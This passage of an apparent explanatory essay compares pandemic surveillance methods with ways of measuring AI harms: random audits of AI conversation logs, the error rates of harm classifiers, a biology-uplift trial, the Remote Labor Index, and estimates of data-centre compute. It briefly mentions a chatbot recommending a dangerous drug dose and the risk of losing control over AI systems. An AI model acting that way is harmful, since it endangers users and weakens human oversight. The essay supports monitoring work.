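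*Integrating wastewater and randomised prevalence survey data for national COVID surveillance* (Li, Diggle and Blangiardo, 2024) tested how well sewage readings could replace local surveys. Across 40 weeks, the readings rose and fell with infections in 260 of 307 English local areas, but the relationship was much stronger in some regions than in others. The researchers gave a model all the data for the first 20 weeks and withheld the local infection rates for the next 20.

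With wastewater data alone, the model's estimates tended to be too low. They improved greatly when Li and colleagues added the national infection rate from a random survey. Compared with using the national rate alone, adding wastewater data reduced the error in local estimates by about 12%. The team therefore recommends keeping a small random survey to estimate how many people are infected, and using wastewater to track where infections are changing.

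### Random samples of real AI use

The comparisons between these pandemic measures and AI are inferences. The closest equivalent of REACT-1 would be a random sample of real conversations and agent runs, checked by people outside the company. Drawing the sample would be easier than in a survey of infections, because AI companies keep logs of much of what their models do, and an auditor could use those instead of needing millions of people to return a swab. Evaluation awareness would also matter less, because the model would be doing real work.

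No outside body seems to publish such a survey regularly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the US government report that Gasser and colleagues cite, is based on three workshops with experts from government, industry and universities and a review of 87 papers. It found that developers now commonly test models before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and that companies share little information about incidents.

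Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. If one conversation in 10,000 does harm, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful conversations. When reviewers find none in n conversations, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, they would need to find around 100 harmful conversations, which at one in 10,000 means checking about a million.

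Reviewers could save effort by concentrating on the conversations that a classifier flags. Suppose it flags 0.1% of conversations and 8% of those are harmful, which is 0.8 per 10,000 conversations overall. If reviewers also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, the classifier could still have missed up to three per 10,000, almost four times as many as it found.

Privacy is the other obstacle. For medical records, Rosenfeld and Tibshirani proposed that each hospital system run an agreed search on its own computers and send back only the totals. AI companies could do the same with a classifier that an auditor supplies. But somebody still has to read some conversations to find out how often the classifier is wrong. If the auditor reads only those of users who consent, people planning a crime will presumably refuse, and the sample will have the same non-response problem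 as REACT-1.

A sample of company logs would also leave out open-weight models that people run on their own computers. The ONS survey similarly left out care homes, where the virus was most dangerous. And a transcript usually ends before any harm occurs, so a reviewer can see that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, but not whether the user took it.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

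A randomised trial can measure what people do with an AI model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

Comparing how people perform in the lab with and without AI gives better evidence about danger than a model's score on written questions, because someone can get perfect instructions from a chatbot and still contaminate the sample. Randomly assigning access to the AI should make the two groups alike in other ways, such as skill and motivation.

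The lack of a significant difference makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Suppose half of the 153 people had AI help, and that it raised their chance of finishing the tasks from 20% to 30%. A trial of that size would detect the improvement only about three times in ten.

The result also applies only to novices and to models that were well over a year old by December 2026. Trained biologists might benefit more, because they could follow the AI's advice more easily, or less, because they already know much of it. The trial would be much more valuable if it were repeated each year with the same tasks and new participants. It would still have to use harmless tasks in place of making a weapon, which no ethical trial could include.

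### Paid work judged against professionals

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika et al. (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that somebody had paid for and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

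The index has a more meaningful standard than most benchmarks because the work had a paying customer and can be compared with a professional's result. It also shows differences between models that a combined score can hide. Fable 5.2 is only five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it matches professionals on about twice as many freelance projects.

The index is still a benchmark, so contamination, saturation and elicitation can affect its scores, and the judges may disagree about whether a design is good enough. The projects are a selection, and a freelancer also has to find clients, ask what they want and deal with complaints, so the score of 41.3% does not mean that AI could take over 41.3% of freelance work. The index does not measure danger directly, but an agent that can complete a week's paid work unaided could probably do more damage if someone misused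 it.

### Computing capacity seen from outside

AI leaves physical traces too. A large data centre needs buildings, cooling equipment and a power supply, which outsiders can often see in satellite images or find in planning documents. A simple estimate of its capacity is

computing capacity = (electrical power / power per chip) × speed per chip.

If a site uses 300 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site can power about 200,000 chips. If the chips are half as fast as the analyst assumes, the site has half the estimated computing capacity but looks the same from above.

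Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones are less energy-efficient. Comparing power supplies alone would have made the gap look smaller.

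These estimates resemble wastewater readings because a company cannot easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city, just as people cannot opt out of sewage sampling. But in both cases, the relationship between the measurement and what it is meant to track can change. Capacity does not show whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers or standing idle. Better methods also allow developers to do more with the same chips. At the pace of improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a data centre with the same capacity can do the equivalent of 2.8 times as much computing after a year.

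### Why AI has no count of all deaths

Excess mortality worked as a measure because most rich countries already registered every death, for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. Analysts could therefore look for an unusual total without knowing which deaths the virus had caused, but nothing similar exists for AI.

The harms that worry researchers most, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems, have not happened, so there is nothing to count. Their absence is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the risk were the same every year, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 26% a year. Past years are an even poorer guide if each year's models are more capable than the last.

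Many of the harms AI already causes are not recorded anywhere. No office records every person who becomes dependent on a chatbot, loses a job offer because of a biased program, or believes a fabricated video. Collisions involving self-driving test cars in California are a rare exception.

Some totals do exist, such as losses from fraud, but AI's effect on them would be hard to detect. The pandemic's effect on deaths was sudden and very large. In Peru, the worst-affected country in the WHO's estimates, deaths over two years were almost double the expected number. Suppose instead that a country normally loses about $10 billion a year to fraud, give or take $500 million, and AI adds $200 million in the first year, $400 million in the second and $600 million in the third. The first two increases would fall within the normal variation. By the time the effect was large enough to notice, a baseline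 fitted to recent years would include part of it, so an analyst using that baseline would underestimate the harm.
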